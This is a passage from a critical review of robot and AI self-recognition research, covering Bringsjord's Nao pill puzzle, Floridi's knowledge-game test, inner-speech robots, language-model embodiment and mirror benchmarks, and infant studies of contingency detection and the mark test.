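But Bringsjord's group supplied, as premises, almost everything that makes the mark test difficult. The premises include Mitchell's mirror correspondence and a rule for matching movements. Anyone who copied two waves in time would also satisfy that rule. Hoffmann and colleagues' Nao had to learn what its face normally looked like, while Cogito starts with a concept of a red splotch and a desire not to have one. Under the last premise as printed, Cogito believes at every moment that it has no splotch, which contradicts what it concludes from the mirror.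 The group says that Cogito can "provably" pass, but a proof shows only that the behaviour follows from the premises, not that the premises would hold for a robot facing a real mirror.

### Bringsjord's formal answer and Floridi's reply

Bringsjord regarded the mirror test as much easier than Floridi's tablet version. Bringsjord (2010), in *Meeting Floridi's challenge to artificial intelligence from the knowledge-game test for self-consciousness*, argued that AI based on formal logic could win the tablet version in the foreseeable future. He expressed the game in logic and set out a proof that a robot could use to answer correctly. His group later explained that the robot would have to say "I don't know", hear that it had said so, and store what it heard in a form it could reason about.

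Floridi (2010) replied in *The Philosophy of Information* that he had proposed a test, not a challenge. "John cannot run the marathon" is a challenge, while "if John can run the marathon, he is fit" describes a test. He readily conceded that artificial agents might pass one day. But he insisted that a player must pass regularly and without help from a favourable setting, just as someone who can "read" only a text they have memorised can't really read. He also quoted Bringsjord's admission that existing and foreseeable AI was helpless against an arbitrary question in natural language.

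That admission is now out of date, since large language models routinely answer questions that nobody prepared them for. Floridi also predicted that foreseeable artificial agents would lose the drinks version of the game because they could not understand language, and these models have undermined that prediction too. Federico Gobbo and Marco Benini later applied the game to programming in *Why zombies cannot write significant source code* (2013) and concluded that agents without consciousness had no hope of writing significant programs. Language models now write such programs, so either they are conscious or the argument is wrong, and the second explanation requires far fewer assumptions.

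### "I don't know" in a simulator

The 2015 paper describes two demonstrations. The first took place in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulator the group had built with a game engine. Three simulated robots shared a room with five pills, two of which were dumbing pills. The researchers gave a harmless pill to R3, the robot they wanted to test.

Its starting knowledge came to five statements. In words, they are:

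- A robot that swallows a dumbing pill can't say anything afterwards. All the robots know this, and know that the others know it.
- R3 swallowed either a dumbing pill or a placebo at time t2.
- The moments t1 to t5 follow one another in order.
- If a robot knows that p implies q, and knows p, it knows q.
- If a robot knows that p implies not-q, and knows q, it knows not-p.

A person then typed in a question, which asked whether R3 knew at t4 that it had not taken a dumbing pill at t2:

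K(R3, t4, not(happens(action(R3, ingestDumbPill), t2)))

An automated theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, failed to prove which pill R3 took, because the answer doesn't follow from the five statements. R3 jumped into the air to signal that it had a message, which was "I don't know".

The program next received a new premise:

K(I, t4, happens(action(I\*, S(I\*, t4, "I don't know")), t4))

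This means "I know that I myself said 'I don't know' at t4". With this new premise, the proof takes little more than one step. Let p be "R3 took a dumbing pill" and q be "R3 said something afterwards". The first statement gives "p implies not-q", the new premise gives q, and the last statement in the list then gives not-p. R3 jumped again and displayed a success message.

R3 did not hear anything. This version of the reasoning software could not handle perception, so the researchers gave the prover the finished sentence, including the symbol for "I myself". They say this input stands in for a complex perceptual process, in which a real robot would detect its own voice and perhaps the vibration of its speaker. The new premise did not make the prover run again, so a person had to type the question a second time. Bringsjord's group calls this a very slight departure from the 2010 version.

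Recognising that the speaker is oneself is a small matter of programming, but for Floridi's purposes it is the whole point of the game, and the researchers supplied it by hand. The simulation shows that a prover can draw the right conclusion from first-person knowledge once it has some, but not how a robot could acquire that knowledge.

### Three Naos, two of them muted

The second demonstration used three real Nao robots. A tap on a sensor on each robot's head stood for swallowing a pill, and the researchers muted two of the robots. When the tester asked "Which pill did you receive?", software converted the question into a query for the theorem prover. The software was built to assume that a robot swallows the pill it receives and that the questioner wants to know what the robot knows at the moment it speaks.

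All three provers failed, and all three robots tried to say "I don't know", but only one was audible. It heard itself, added this to its stored knowledge and ran the proof again. It then apologised and said that it now knew the answer, because it had proved that it had not been given a dumbing pill.

Here a robot did detect a sound, and nobody had to repeat the question, but the paper does not explain how the robot established that the voice was its own. In *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brody, Barham and colleagues (2016) judged that the system seemed to rely on external signs of its speech and not on knowledge that it had started speaking. A robot that recognises itself by its voice could mistake a recording, or another robot with the same speech software, for itself.

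The three Naos illustrate that risk. The two muted robots could presumably hear the third. If their software had treated any "I don't know" as their own, they would have wrongly concluded that they could speak, and nobody would have heard the mistake because they were muted. Bringsjord and colleagues do not report what the muted robots concluded. A useful control would have been to mute only one robot, or to mute all three and play a recording.

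Muting two robots also changed the game. In Floridi's version, all the tablets that the prisoners take are harmless, so a zombie can win by counting three voices. Counting does not work when only one robot can speak, but elimination could. A robot that knew there were only two dumbing pills, and noticed that both of its neighbours had stayed silent, could conclude that its own pill was harmless. This is the same reasoning as in the fez puzzle, and it does not require the robot to recognise its own voice. The Naos probably did not reason this way, because the number of pills is not among the premises listed in the paper.

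Brody and colleagues had encountered the problem of self-generated speech in their own laboratory. They had programmed a Baxter robot to respond to any command containing the name "Julia" by pointing at another robot and saying "I see Julia and I'm pointing to her". The robot heard its own sentence, treated it as a new command, and pointed and spoke again until someone stopped it. To fix this, they had the robot keep a copy of each outgoing utterance and compare it with what the microphone picked up. If the two match, the robot treats the speech as its own and does not react. If it is speaking but hears nothing, it asks whether its microphone is muted.

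That method would give a Nao better grounds for the premise "I spoke". It would also let a muted Nao solve the puzzle, since a robot that tries to speak and hears nothing has evidence that it received a dumbing pill. The muted robots in the demonstration could not conclude this from the paper's premises, which state that a dumbed robot can't speak but not that an undumbed robot always succeeds when it tries.

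### The missing step from "I" to "R3"

The published proof has a gap at the point Perry thought most important. The new premise is that *I\** spoke, but the question is whether *R3* took a dumbing pill. Connecting the two requires the information that I\* is R3, which is the robot's version of "and I believe that I am John Perry". The five starting statements do not include it.

According to the group's own theorem, the logic does not allow a first-person belief to prove anything about a named individual. The software must therefore have treated I\* and R3 as the same robot, either through an unstated premise or because the programmers used the two symbols interchangeably. An engineer could easily repair the proof by adding a premise that links the two symbols or by asking the question in terms of I\*. But the special symbol matters less to the current proof than the paper suggests, because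 the same proof would have worked more directly if the researchers had written "R3 said 'I don't know'" instead.

### A record of one's own output

A sceptic could therefore say that the robot needs only a record of its output and a name for itself. The Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University made a similar criticism soon after the news coverage. Its *Did three Nao robots pass a test for artificial consciousness?* called the reports of self-consciousness "a gross exaggeration" and argued that the robots applied well-known patterns of reasoning and had to remember only what they had said. It accepted that self-observation is probably necessary for self-consciousness, but denied that it is sufficient and doubted that the robots' kind was very relevant.

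The Utrecht criticism is right that the achievement is small, but the robot needed more than memory to succeed. All three Naos tried to say "I don't know", so all three could have kept a record of the attempt, but only the successful one had evidence that the words had come out. A program with no theorem prover and no symbol for "I" could do the same by sending a phrase to its loudspeaker, listening for it and reporting "no dumbing pill" if it heard a match.

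Floridi could reply that such a program wins only one instance of the game, and he supplied a variant that tests this. In the variant, the tablets paralyse the arms and the players answer by raising a hand. A person who had understood the first puzzle would solve this one immediately. The Naos' main premise covers only speech, so they would need a new premise about arms and some way to detect that an arm had gone up. The paper also does not meet Floridi's demand for regular success, because it does not report the number of trials or failures. Bringsjord told Vice that the Naos sometimes failed for reasons the team could not explain, even after checking all the code.

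This reply protects Floridi's test from the short program, but it weakens the test's link to self-consciousness. If the robot's success on the tablet version doesn't count until it succeeds on many variations, then much of what Floridi attributed to self-consciousness comes from generality. A better program might handle arms, legs and voices by the same rule: if I could not do something in a certain state, and I have just done it, I am not in that state. Sceptics would say that this program, like the short one, has only a record and a name.

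Bringsjord can answer differently because he agrees with most of the objection. He is interested in the logical structure of self-consciousness and does not claim that the robot has anything more. On this view, a record tied to a symbol with the right logical behaviour is part of that structure. His defence is consistent, but it requires the symbol to behave that way in the working system, and the gap between I\* and R3 leaves this in doubt.

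### Zombies in the paper, self-awareness in the news

A disclaimer near the beginning of the 2015 paper states that Bringsjord does not believe any of its robots are self-conscious. He holds that true self-consciousness requires phenomenal consciousness, which he considers impossible for a mere machine, and he calls all computers and robots "zombies". Some of his co-authors may disagree, but according to the paper this makes no difference to the engineering. The group's approach, Psychometric AI, replaces the question of whether a robot can be self-conscious with whether it can pass a specified test.

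This conflicts with Floridi's claim that zombies can't win the tablet version of the test, which Bringsjord adopted. If the Nao won and is a zombie, that claim is false. Floridi could defend it by denying that the Nao met his standard for passing. Bringsjord defends a weaker claim, that the winner has met some of the structural requirements for self-consciousness. Much of the press instead concluded that the robot was self-aware, which would also remove the conflict.

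CNN (2015) reported that the Nao had become "conscious of its own words and actions" and that such self-awareness had been unheard of. The Robot Report's *Robot passes self awareness test* described the moment the robot heard its voice as "when it becomes self-aware". A Business Insider headline credited Bringsjord with creating the world's first self-aware robot. In the Independent, Hooton's *A robot has passed a self-awareness test* (2015) reported that the robot had passed the classic wise-men puzzle, the version Floridi thought any reasoning machine could win. But Hooton added that the researchers knew their simple test hardly amounted to consciousness.

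Unlike other reports, Gizmodo's *This Robot Just Passed a Rudimentary Self-awareness Test* explained that passing this test of self-awareness is not a measure of self-awareness. It also warned that the robots' cuteness and human-like gestures encourage people to overestimate them.

Both the reporters and the researchers contributed to the confusion. The paper's title refers to robots that pass "human tests of self-consciousness", and the disclaimer appears only in the text. In an email quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Experimental robot shows signs of self-awareness*, Bringsjord wrote that the game requires "a form of genuine self-understanding". He was more careful with Vice, speaking of a "logical and a mathematical correlate to self-consciousness". In Business Insider's *The man who created the world's first self aware robot*, he said robots had yet to achieve self-awareness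 in real time, by which he meant responding physically to situations nobody had programmed them for.

### Cognitive consciousness

Bringsjord later named the ability that interests him "cognitive consciousness." In *The Theory of Cognitive Consciousness, and Λ (Lambda)*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2020) present a theory of it and a measure, Λ, of how much of it a system has. In a related workshop paper, they argue that a machine with a high Λ would clearly be powerful. They attribute much of humanity's control over its environment to cognitive consciousness, and they think that other species have little of it or, in some cases, none.

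Bringsjord was still defending the idea in 2024, when he compared it with integrated information theory in *Consciousness Conundrum*, a Mind Matters podcast interview. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far a system forms a unified whole instead of a collection of separate parts, while Bringsjord's theory measures cognitive power. A score for cognitive power could rank the Naos against other reasoning machines, and Bringsjord could accept a high score for a robot and still call it a zombie.

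## Robots that report on themselves in words

The Nao that solved the pill puzzle had to speak, because it used the sound of its own voice as evidence. But a robot that says "that is me" in front of a mirror may add very little by speaking. An engineer could connect Nico's 2007 classifier to a speech synthesiser and have it say the sentence whenever the probability of "self" passed 90%. A listener would learn nothing more than the label on the screen already showed. Amsterdam accepted naming oneself as a pass for infants, but they had not been programmed to say their names at a mirror.

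A sentence adds something to a classification if the robot then uses it, for example to work out another fact about its body. The sentence's source also matters, and researchers can test it by changing only what the robot senses. Covering the camera, removing the mirror or feeding in another robot's sensor readings should change a report based on sensing, but may not change one that comes from a programmed rule or a language model's training text.

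### Inner speech

Psychologists call silent self-talk inner speech, and some think people need it to reflect on themselves. *Developing Self-Awareness in Robots via Inner Speech* (Chella, Pipitone and colleagues, 2020) draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's account of how it develops, in which children first hear instructions from a caregiver, then repeat them aloud to themselves, and eventually do so silently. Chella and colleagues want robots to have a version of this ability, and suggest that a self-aware robot should be able to state its name, age and birthday. A talking toy can give the same answers, so the interesting question is how the robot produces them.

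Chella and Pipitone describe a loop in which the robot puts a thought into words, takes its own speech back in as input, perceives the new situation and begins again. According to *Automation Inner Speech as an Anthropomorphic Feature Affecting Human Trust*, the AI researcher Luc Steels had already argued that artificial agents could find and repair mistakes in their language by processing their own speech as if they had heard it.

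Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *What robots want?*, put such a loop into Pepper, a humanoid robot, which helped a person set a table. They built it with ACT-R, a software framework for modelling human thought. The program has a memory of stored facts and a set of production rules, each of which triggers an action when its conditions are met. When the person says "Give me the napkin", the program goes through these steps:

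1. It picks out the words "give" and "napkin", looks up their meaning and retrieves the thought "I have to pick the napkin".
2. Pepper asks itself aloud where the napkin is.
3. A component that serves as an inner ear registers the question.
4. A rule for "where" questions retrieves a reply from memory: "I did not pick it before. I can pick it now!"
5. Pepper speaks the reply, the inner ear registers it, and the cycle repeats until no rule calls for more speech.

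Pipitone and Chella had stored the rules of etiquette in Pepper's memory, and at the start of each trial they gave it the layout of the table and the state of its own parts. In some trials, that information included a simulated fault. When Pepper talked about a fault in its body, it was using information the researchers had supplied, and it would have reported the same fault even if all its parts were working.

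Pepper completed 26 of 30 tasks when it talked to itself and 18 of 30 when it did not, according to Freethink's *We can now hear an AI robot's thought process*. However, only one person took part, and that person could hear Pepper describe the problem and respond. Some of the improvement therefore came from Pepper telling this person about the problem, which is useful but different from self-knowledge.

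### "That is me" by self-talk

In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) applied the method to recognizing a reflection. Their robot converted signals into symbols, talked to itself about them and inferred whether the robot in the mirror was itself. They contrasted this with kinesthetic-visual matching, which uses perceptual and motion data. They aimed to show that reasoning in words could make self-recognition robust. In a later paper with other colleagues, they called the results "suggestive".

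Reasoning of this kind can be no better than the symbols it starts from. In a hypothetical case, the vision software passes on the statement "the robot in front of me raised its arm when I raised mine", which a single rule could turn into "that is me". The vision software would already have done the hard part, matching the observed movement to the robot's own. The report would depend on sensing, since a figure that moved differently would produce a different statement, but the self-talk would contribute only the last step.

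Self-talk could contribute more by connecting the conclusion to other things the robot knows, such as that the robot in the mirror has a mark. But Cogito made that connection with a theorem prover, so a voice isn't necessary for it. A researcher could test whether hearing its own self-talk makes a difference to the robot by disconnecting the inner ear, leaving every fact and rule in place, and checking whether the robot still recognised its reflection.

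A later experiment shows that a robot can easily make a correct statement about itself without sensing anything. Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, wrote Pepper's lines beforehand so that everyone would hear comparable speech. In one exchange, Pepper warns itself that knives are dangerous, then adds, "But I'm robot, the knife never hurts me". Pepper is indeed a robot, but it retrieved this first-person sentence from memory and would have said it even with its camera covered.

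Such sentences still affect the people who hear them. Of the 51 participants, 33 worked with a Pepper that talked to itself and 18 with one that spoke only to them. The self-talk affected how animate and intelligent the robot seemed to people. Many people assigned to the second group dropped out, which weakens the comparison. Stockholm School of Economics' *New article by Magnus Soderlund* describes a related experiment, in which people rated a household robot's service more highly when it seemed able to recognise itself. They also thought it was more able to learn and to understand other minds. A robot that says "that is me" may therefore lead people to believe it can do far more than it has demonstrated.

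### Learning words for actions at a mirror

Steels had meanwhile used a mirror to connect robots' words to their bodies. In *The robot in the mirror* (Steels and Spranger, 2008), humanoid robots begin without names for actions, categories for recognising other robots' movements, or information about how a movement they see relates to one they can make. A robot can learn this relation by making a movement in front of a mirror, recording what its reflection looks like and storing the two together.

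The robots then play what Steels and Spranger call the Action Game. One robot uses a word to ask another for an action. If the hearer performs the intended action, the speaker signals success. Otherwise the speaker performs the action itself, so the hearer can learn what the word means. Over many games, the robots develop a shared vocabulary without being given one. In *How Experience of the Body Shapes Language about Space*, Steels and Spranger describe a version with postures such as standing and sitting.

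These words depend on sensing much more than Pepper's lines about the knife do. A robot that had paired "sit" with the wrong picture would reject correct responses or perform the wrong posture itself, and the error would show up in the game. Steels and Spranger supplied the game and the strategies for repairing misunderstandings, but the robots had to learn what each word meant.

However, the words name actions, and a robot can obey "sit" without a word for itself. The mirror training taught the robots what their movements look like from outside, which a robot needs to know to understand a request or to imitate. But the robots never had to decide whose reflection they were watching, because the training was based on the assumption that it was their own.

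### Asking a language model what it is

A large language model has learned from a great deal of text about robots, so it can describe a robot fluently before it receives any sensor data. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether such a model could work out, without a mirror, what kind of body it was in. They connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepts images as well as text, to a wheeled robot called the Mecabot Pro.

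At each step, the model received the robot's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, a camera image, and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight directions. It also received a summary of its earlier answers. It then had to state what kind of entity it was, how big it was, how it moved and what surrounded it. The researchers avoided technical words that would give away the answer, so the prompt referred to "sources of information" instead of sensors. They required an estimate every time, so the model could not answer "unknown".

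The model first described itself as a "static sensing unit" but soon settled on a mobile indoor robot, though it never identified the exact robot model. On a scale from 0 to 5, its answers averaged 3.27 for identity, 3.37 for movement, 3.14 for size and 2.59 for surroundings. These scores are hard to interpret because Gemini 2.0 Flash also did the scoring, and it scored size leniently. On average, the model estimated the robot to be less than half its true length and about 50% too tall, which implies roughly 40% of the real volume. The amount of data is also unclear. The researchers report 657 observations from three and a half minutes of exploration, but their stated rate of one sample a second would have produced about 210.

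They then removed one source of information at a time:

- Without the camera, the average identity score fell to 1.66. The model often described itself as an inspection drone holding a fixed position in the air.
- Without the summary of earlier answers, the scores swung between 0 and 5 from one step to the next, especially for movement.
- Without any one of the other sensors, the scores changed little, probably because the remaining readings contained much of the same information.

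The drone error is the best evidence that the reports depended on sensing, because stored text alone would have produced the same answer with or without the camera. The error also shows how the model used its training text to fill a gap. When it lost the camera's view of the floor, it went beyond "something that moves and measures distances" and described a familiar kind of machine with a job to do. The ban on answering "unknown" encouraged this.

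The test leaves open whether the model identified *itself*. Someone reading the same log in an office could conclude that it came from a small wheeled robot without believing that they were one. The prompt told the model that the data concerned its own body, so the model only had to work out what sort of body it was. The answer format may also have helped, since the researchers describe the identity field with the examples "a robot, a car or a human being". A useful control would be to give the model recordings from a drone or a car under the same prompt. If its answers matched the recordings, that would confirm that they depended on the data, but also that the model would describe any body it was given as its own. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest future tests on other robots.

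The model did not drive the robot either. A separate mapping program chose the route, so Gemini, unlike Nico and TIAGo, could not compare its own commands with the movements that followed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call self-recognition a necessary condition for a sense of agency, but they do not claim to have tested for one.

They also place the system on the psychologist Philippe Rochat's scale of self-awareness and credit it with part of the third level, which they describe as recognising one's mirror image as oneself. They give this credit because the model classified itself as a ground-based robot. That is different from recognising one's reflection, since a person could know that they are human and still fail to recognise themselves in a mirror.

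They concluded from their statistical analysis that identifying oneself comes before understanding one's movement. The evidence for this order is weak. The model produced all four answers together, and its earlier answers influenced the later ones, so the observations were not independent. The camera test is consistent with their conclusion, but the model could equally have inferred flight from the missing image first and then chosen "drone" to match.

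### Removing the mirror

The coloured-cube experiment by Ziliotto and colleagues includes the control that most robot studies lack. In the basic task, the agent could learn its colour from a mirror. The researchers also ran the task without the mirror, with a false statement about the agent's colour in the instructions, and with other agents in the room. In a final version, clutter partly hid the reflection and the agent had to name its colour instead of choosing a cube. The percentages are based on 21 episodes for each model in each condition.

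| Correct final answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT 5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 90% | 71% | 52% | 43% |
| No mirror | 52% | 14% | 19% | 38% |
| Mirror and a false statement | 14% | 43% | 52% | 38% |
| Mirror and other agents | 67% | 67% | 38% | 71% |
| Partly hidden reflection | 48% | 14% | 24% | 19% |

Without a mirror, nothing in view showed the agent's colour, so correct choices had to come from guesses or from regularities in the task. Claude was still right about half the time, so its high score with the mirror overstates how much it relied on the reflection. Qwen scored lower than Claude with the mirror, but its score fell by 57 percentage points when the mirror was removed, compared with 38 for Claude. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from nine correct episodes to eight, which gives almost no reason to think the mirror guided its choices in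 the basic task.

The agents, unlike the model on the Mecabot, could answer "unknown" when asked for their own colour. Claude still named a colour in every episode without a mirror, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95% of them, and GPT 5.1 in 38%. A confident first-person statement from one of these systems is therefore poor evidence that it has seen anything relevant.

A false statement could also lead a model to choose wrongly despite the mirror. Claude had the mirror in view in every episode with the misleading statement but chose correctly in only 14%, while GPT 5.1 did as well as before. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named its true colour at some point in 95% of these episodes but went to the right cube in 33%. When it named its colour correctly but went to the wrong cube, the report did not control its action, so it added little by the standard of a report that the robot goes on to use.

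Ziliotto and colleagues present the benchmark as a test of a functional ability, not of self-awareness in a philosophical sense. Its samples are small. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with other agents in the room than without them, although their presence should make the task harder, and this result may be partly due to chance.

### Physical robots

Mirror tests of this kind on physical robots have so far concerned objects. Liu and colleagues tested two controllers on a Franka robot arm, running each 40 times in every condition. The controllers are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One, called π0.5, completed 77.5% of its tasks without a mirror, 52.5% beside an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. The other, FastWAM, completed 60%, 30% and 10% in the same conditions. Each controller stacked blocks successfully in eight of ten attempts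 on an ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one.

A mirror is also an obstacle, so in simulation Liu and colleagues replaced the upright mirrors with plain panels of the same shape. For the two controllers they compared, at least half of the mirror-specific failures happened without the robot touching the mirror or the panel, so the reflections themselves were probably disrupting the controllers.

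OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that operated the simulated robot by calling movement tools, did better. It completed 65% of its tasks without a mirror, 62.5% with one upright mirror and 47.5% on the mirrored tabletop. When a panel hid the real cups and blocks from the main camera but left their reflections visible, Astra touched the real cups in all five attempts and completed the task in one. The wrist cameras could still see some of the objects directly, so Astra may not have located the cups by their reflections.

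None of these controllers had to report anything about itself. No published experiment appears to have put a language model in charge of a physical robot, placed the robot in front of a mirror and asked the model who was there. In a convincing experiment, researchers would use two robots that look different and give the model no description of either. They would switch the model from one robot's cameras and motors to the other's without telling it, and its answer should change to match the new robot. They could then put the robots face to face, with no mirror, and check whether the model's answer was still "that is me".

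## Infants as a yardstick: contingency detection and mirror self-recognition

A robot's builder can choose which parts of mirror self-recognition to include, but children acquire them in order, so psychologists can observe which come first. By five months, a baby can detect contingency well enough to tell a live picture of its own legs from a recording. Babies take about another year to touch a mark on their face when they see it in a mirror. Contingency detection is therefore not enough for mirror self-recognition in people, and most of the robots have demonstrated only contingency detection.

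### Babies watching their own legs

Early studies compared babies' reactions to live and recorded pictures of their faces. The results were hard to interpret because only the live face always looked back when the baby looked at it. In *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, Bahrick and Watson (1985) avoided this problem by filming only legs. They sat each baby in front of two television screens for four minutes. One showed the baby's own legs live, and the other usually showed a recording of the previous baby's legs. All the babies wore yellow booties. Each baby's live picture became the next baby's recording, so the two kinds of picture contained similar amounts of movement.

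| Age | Babies | Baby's view of its real legs | Recording shown beside the live picture | Share of looking time spent on the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 20 | Clear | Another baby's legs | 65% |
| 5 months | 20 | Hidden by a bib | Another baby's legs | 66% |
| 5 months | 20 | Hidden by a bib | The baby's own legs, filmed minutes earlier | 69% |
| 3 months | 29 | Hidden by a bib | Another baby's legs | 47% |

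The five-month-olds preferred the recording in all three experiments. In the first, they could have compared the legs on the screen with the legs in front of them, but they still preferred the recording when a bib hid their real legs. They also preferred it when both screens showed the same legs in the same clothes. The babies must have matched what they saw with non-visual information about their own movement. Bahrick and Watson include outgoing motor commands in this information, as well as sensations from the muscles and joints, so the experiments do not show which kind the babies used. Stoytchev's robot arm relied on its motor commands, while Chen and colleagues' humanoid relied on joint readings.

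*Self Detection In Robots* describes an experiment in which Flom and Bahrick put socks covered in luminous dots on five-month-olds and showed them only the moving dots, not the legs. The babies could still tell their own live movements from a recording of another baby's. Stoytchev compared the dots to his robot's coloured markers.

Infants also use more than timing when they watch their own movements. Rochat and Morgan (1995), in *Spatial Determinants in the Perception of Self-Produced Leg Movements*, showed 60 infants, some aged three months and others four to five months, two live views of their own legs side by side. Both views moved in perfect time with the baby's legs. In one experiment the views differed in the orientation of the legs and the direction of movement, and in each of two others they differed in only one of these. Both age groups looked longer at the view that reversed left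 and right, and kicked more while looking at it. A program that used only timing, such as Stoytchev's, would have labeled both views the same.

### Watson's proposal: from perfect to imperfect contingency

A proposal by John Watson, whose two indices Stoytchev built into his robot, may explain why five-month-olds preferred the legs they did not control. Watson proposed that babies form their first idea of a social being from imperfect contingency, such as that of a mother who often responds to a smile, but in her own way and time. A baby's own body responds perfectly. On this view, young babies are first drawn to perfect contingency, which teaches them about their bodies, and later to imperfect contingency, which teaches them about people.

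Bahrick and Watson tested three-month-olds to see whether they would show the earlier preference. As a group they showed none, but individual babies had strong preferences. Fourteen spent less than 40% of their looking time on the other baby's legs, twelve spent more than 60%, and three fell in between. Bahrick and Watson suggest that some babies had already changed their preference and others had not. They also acknowledge the simpler explanation that some babies may have favoured one side whatever the screen showed. It is less likely that the three-month-olds simply could not detect the contingency, because Rochat and Morgan found that babies of that age could distinguish two live views of their own legs.

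These experiments give weaker support to the second half of the proposal, the turn towards imperfect contingency. The recorded legs did not respond to the baby at all, rather than responding imperfectly. A baby who was bored with its own legs, or who liked anything new, would have made the same choice. An experiment in *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) comes closer to a test. Four- and seven-month-olds saw either themselves live on television or an adult imitating them live. They smiled, vocalised and looked differently in the two cases. But the adult also had a different face, so the babies could have reacted differently without noticing that her timing was imperfect.

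It is also unclear how exact a contingency must be to seem perfect to a baby. According to *Body Perception in Newborns*, newborns can distinguish a touch that matches what they see from one that is five seconds out of step, and three-month-olds can do so when the gap is three seconds. *Self or (M)other* cites evidence that even nine-year-olds can judge a sight and a touch 1.2 seconds apart to be simultaneous. Stoytchev's robot accepted deviations of only about a quarter of a second. If babies tolerated delays of a second or more after their own movements, a mother who responded within a second might count as perfectly contingent, and Watson's distinction would have to depend on how reliably she responded or on the form of her response. The human figures concern touch, however, and babies may be stricter about movements they make themselves.

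### The mark test, a year later

Long before they pass the mark test, babies smile and coo at their reflection but ignore a spot of rouge on their faces. Hoffmann and colleagues give the usual age for passing as about 20 months, and Rochat puts the first successes at 18 months. LibreTexts' *Development of Sense of Self* describes a study by Lewis and Brooks of children aged 9 to 24 months, in which most began to touch the rouge on their noses between 15 and 24 months.

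Babies seem to become familiar with their own face before they recognize themselves in a mirror. Bahrick and colleagues showed babies aged two, three, five and eight months films of their own face beside films of another baby's. Rochat reports that by five or six months babies looked longer at the other baby, which suggests that their own face had become familiar. By the middle of the first year, a baby can match a moving picture to its own movements and tell its own face from a stranger's. Rochat thinks both abilities are necessary for self-recognition but not enough, because a baby can find a face familiar without taking it to be its own.

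Synchrony still helps older children recognize themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a study in which Bigelow showed children photographs of themselves or of other children that moved either in or out of step with the viewer, and found that movement served as a cue to self-recognition.

Recordings remove this cue, and children then have trouble for much longer. In experiments by Daniel Povinelli and his colleagues, which Rochat summarises, children of three and younger tended to reach for a large sticker on their head when they saw it on live video, but did not when they saw a recording of the same scene three minutes later. One three-year-old identified the child on the screen as Jennifer, her own name, and then asked "why is she wearing my shirt?" She had the name right but had not connected it with herself, much as Perry knew about the shopper with the torn sack before he realised it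 was him. Her question cannot be explained by the fact that a recording shows only that the sticker was there earlier. Most children did not answer "me" instead of giving their name until they were about four.

Experience with mirrors and pictures also matters, so these ages may not apply to every culture. Rochat recounts the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter's report on adults of the Biami, an isolated people in Papua New Guinea who had presumably never seen a clear reflection. When Carpenter showed them mirrors, photographs and video of themselves, they covered their mouths, ducked their heads and then stood transfixed. This reaction does not show that they lacked a sense of self. Similarly, a child who freezes in front of an unfamiliar mirror instead of touching the mark may be reacting to the mirror, or may have learned to behave differently in front of a strange adult. Carpenter's report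 is an anecdote about first encounters, not a mark test, so it cannot show how much the usual age of passing varies between cultures.

### Rochat's five levels

Rochat arranges these findings into five levels of self-awareness. Below them is a "level 0", at which an individual mistakes the reflection for part of the surroundings or for someone else.

| Level | What it involves at a mirror | Evidence from children | Approximate age |
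|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Differentiation | Registering that seen and felt movements match perfectly | Newborns turn towards a finger on their cheek more than towards their own hand | Birth |
| 2. Situation | Exploring how the reflection relates to one's own body | Babies suck differently on a pacifier if its sound follows the pressure of their mouths | 2 months |
| 3. Identification | Taking the reflection to be "me" | Touching the mark | 18 months |
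| 4. Permanence | Recognising oneself in old pictures and films too | Responding to a delayed video | 3 to 4 years |
| 5. Self-consciousness | Considering how one appears to others | Understanding that other people can hold false beliefs | 4 to 5 years |

He thinks people retain the lower levels. An adult can still be startled by mistaking a reflection for a stranger, as Takeno was by his own family's reflection in Freiburg.

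The scale usefully summarizes the order in which performances appear, but some of its labels go beyond the evidence. Newborns have an easy way to tell their own hand from someone else's finger, because touching their own cheek also produces a sensation in the hand. A machine with touch sensors on its hand and face could make the same distinction with a very simple rule. The pacifier experiment shows that two-month-olds, unlike newborns, respond to the relation between their sucking and a sound, but describing this as a self "situated" in the world is an interpretation.

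The upper levels do not form a neat sequence either. Children begin to look embarrassed at a mirror at around two, well before the age at which Rochat places the fifth level and before most of them pass tests that use delayed video. Rochat takes this embarrassment as an early sign that they are aware of how others see them, but he acknowledges that its relation to later self-consciousness remains largely a mystery.

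### What changes in the second year

One kind of explanation is that children acquire a new concept. *The emergence of consciousness and its role in human development* (2003) distinguishes the "machinery of the self" from a mental state it calls the "idea of me", and treats the second as a foundation for children's social and emotional development. In these terms, the leg experiments measure the machinery and the mark test is meant to measure the idea. Rochat similarly argues that a child who touches the mark is treating the reflection as standing for her body. He points out that children start to use words to contrast themselves with others at about the same age. This timing is suggestive but not strong evidence, because so much else changes in the second year.

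Rochat adds that a face looking straight back at a child normally belongs to someone else, so she has to override a lot of experience to recognise herself in a mirror. Piaget's daughter Jacqueline could say "me" when her father asked who was in the mirror. Yet at 23 months, on the way home from a walk, she said she was going to see her father, her aunt and herself in the mirror, as if listing three people she expected to meet.

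A more modest explanation is that children have to learn where a spot in the mirror is on their own body. Hoffmann and colleagues' process model makes this a separate step. Babies whom researchers prompted to touch their faces recognised themselves earlier, which fits this explanation well. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which researchers attached a buzzer to babies' bodies. Between three and twelve months, babies became better at reaching the buzzer, which they could feel. Children are much older when they can find a spot they can only see, so reaching for a place on the body is probably not the obstacle. Mitchell's stricter theory would also require children to fully understand that objects persist.

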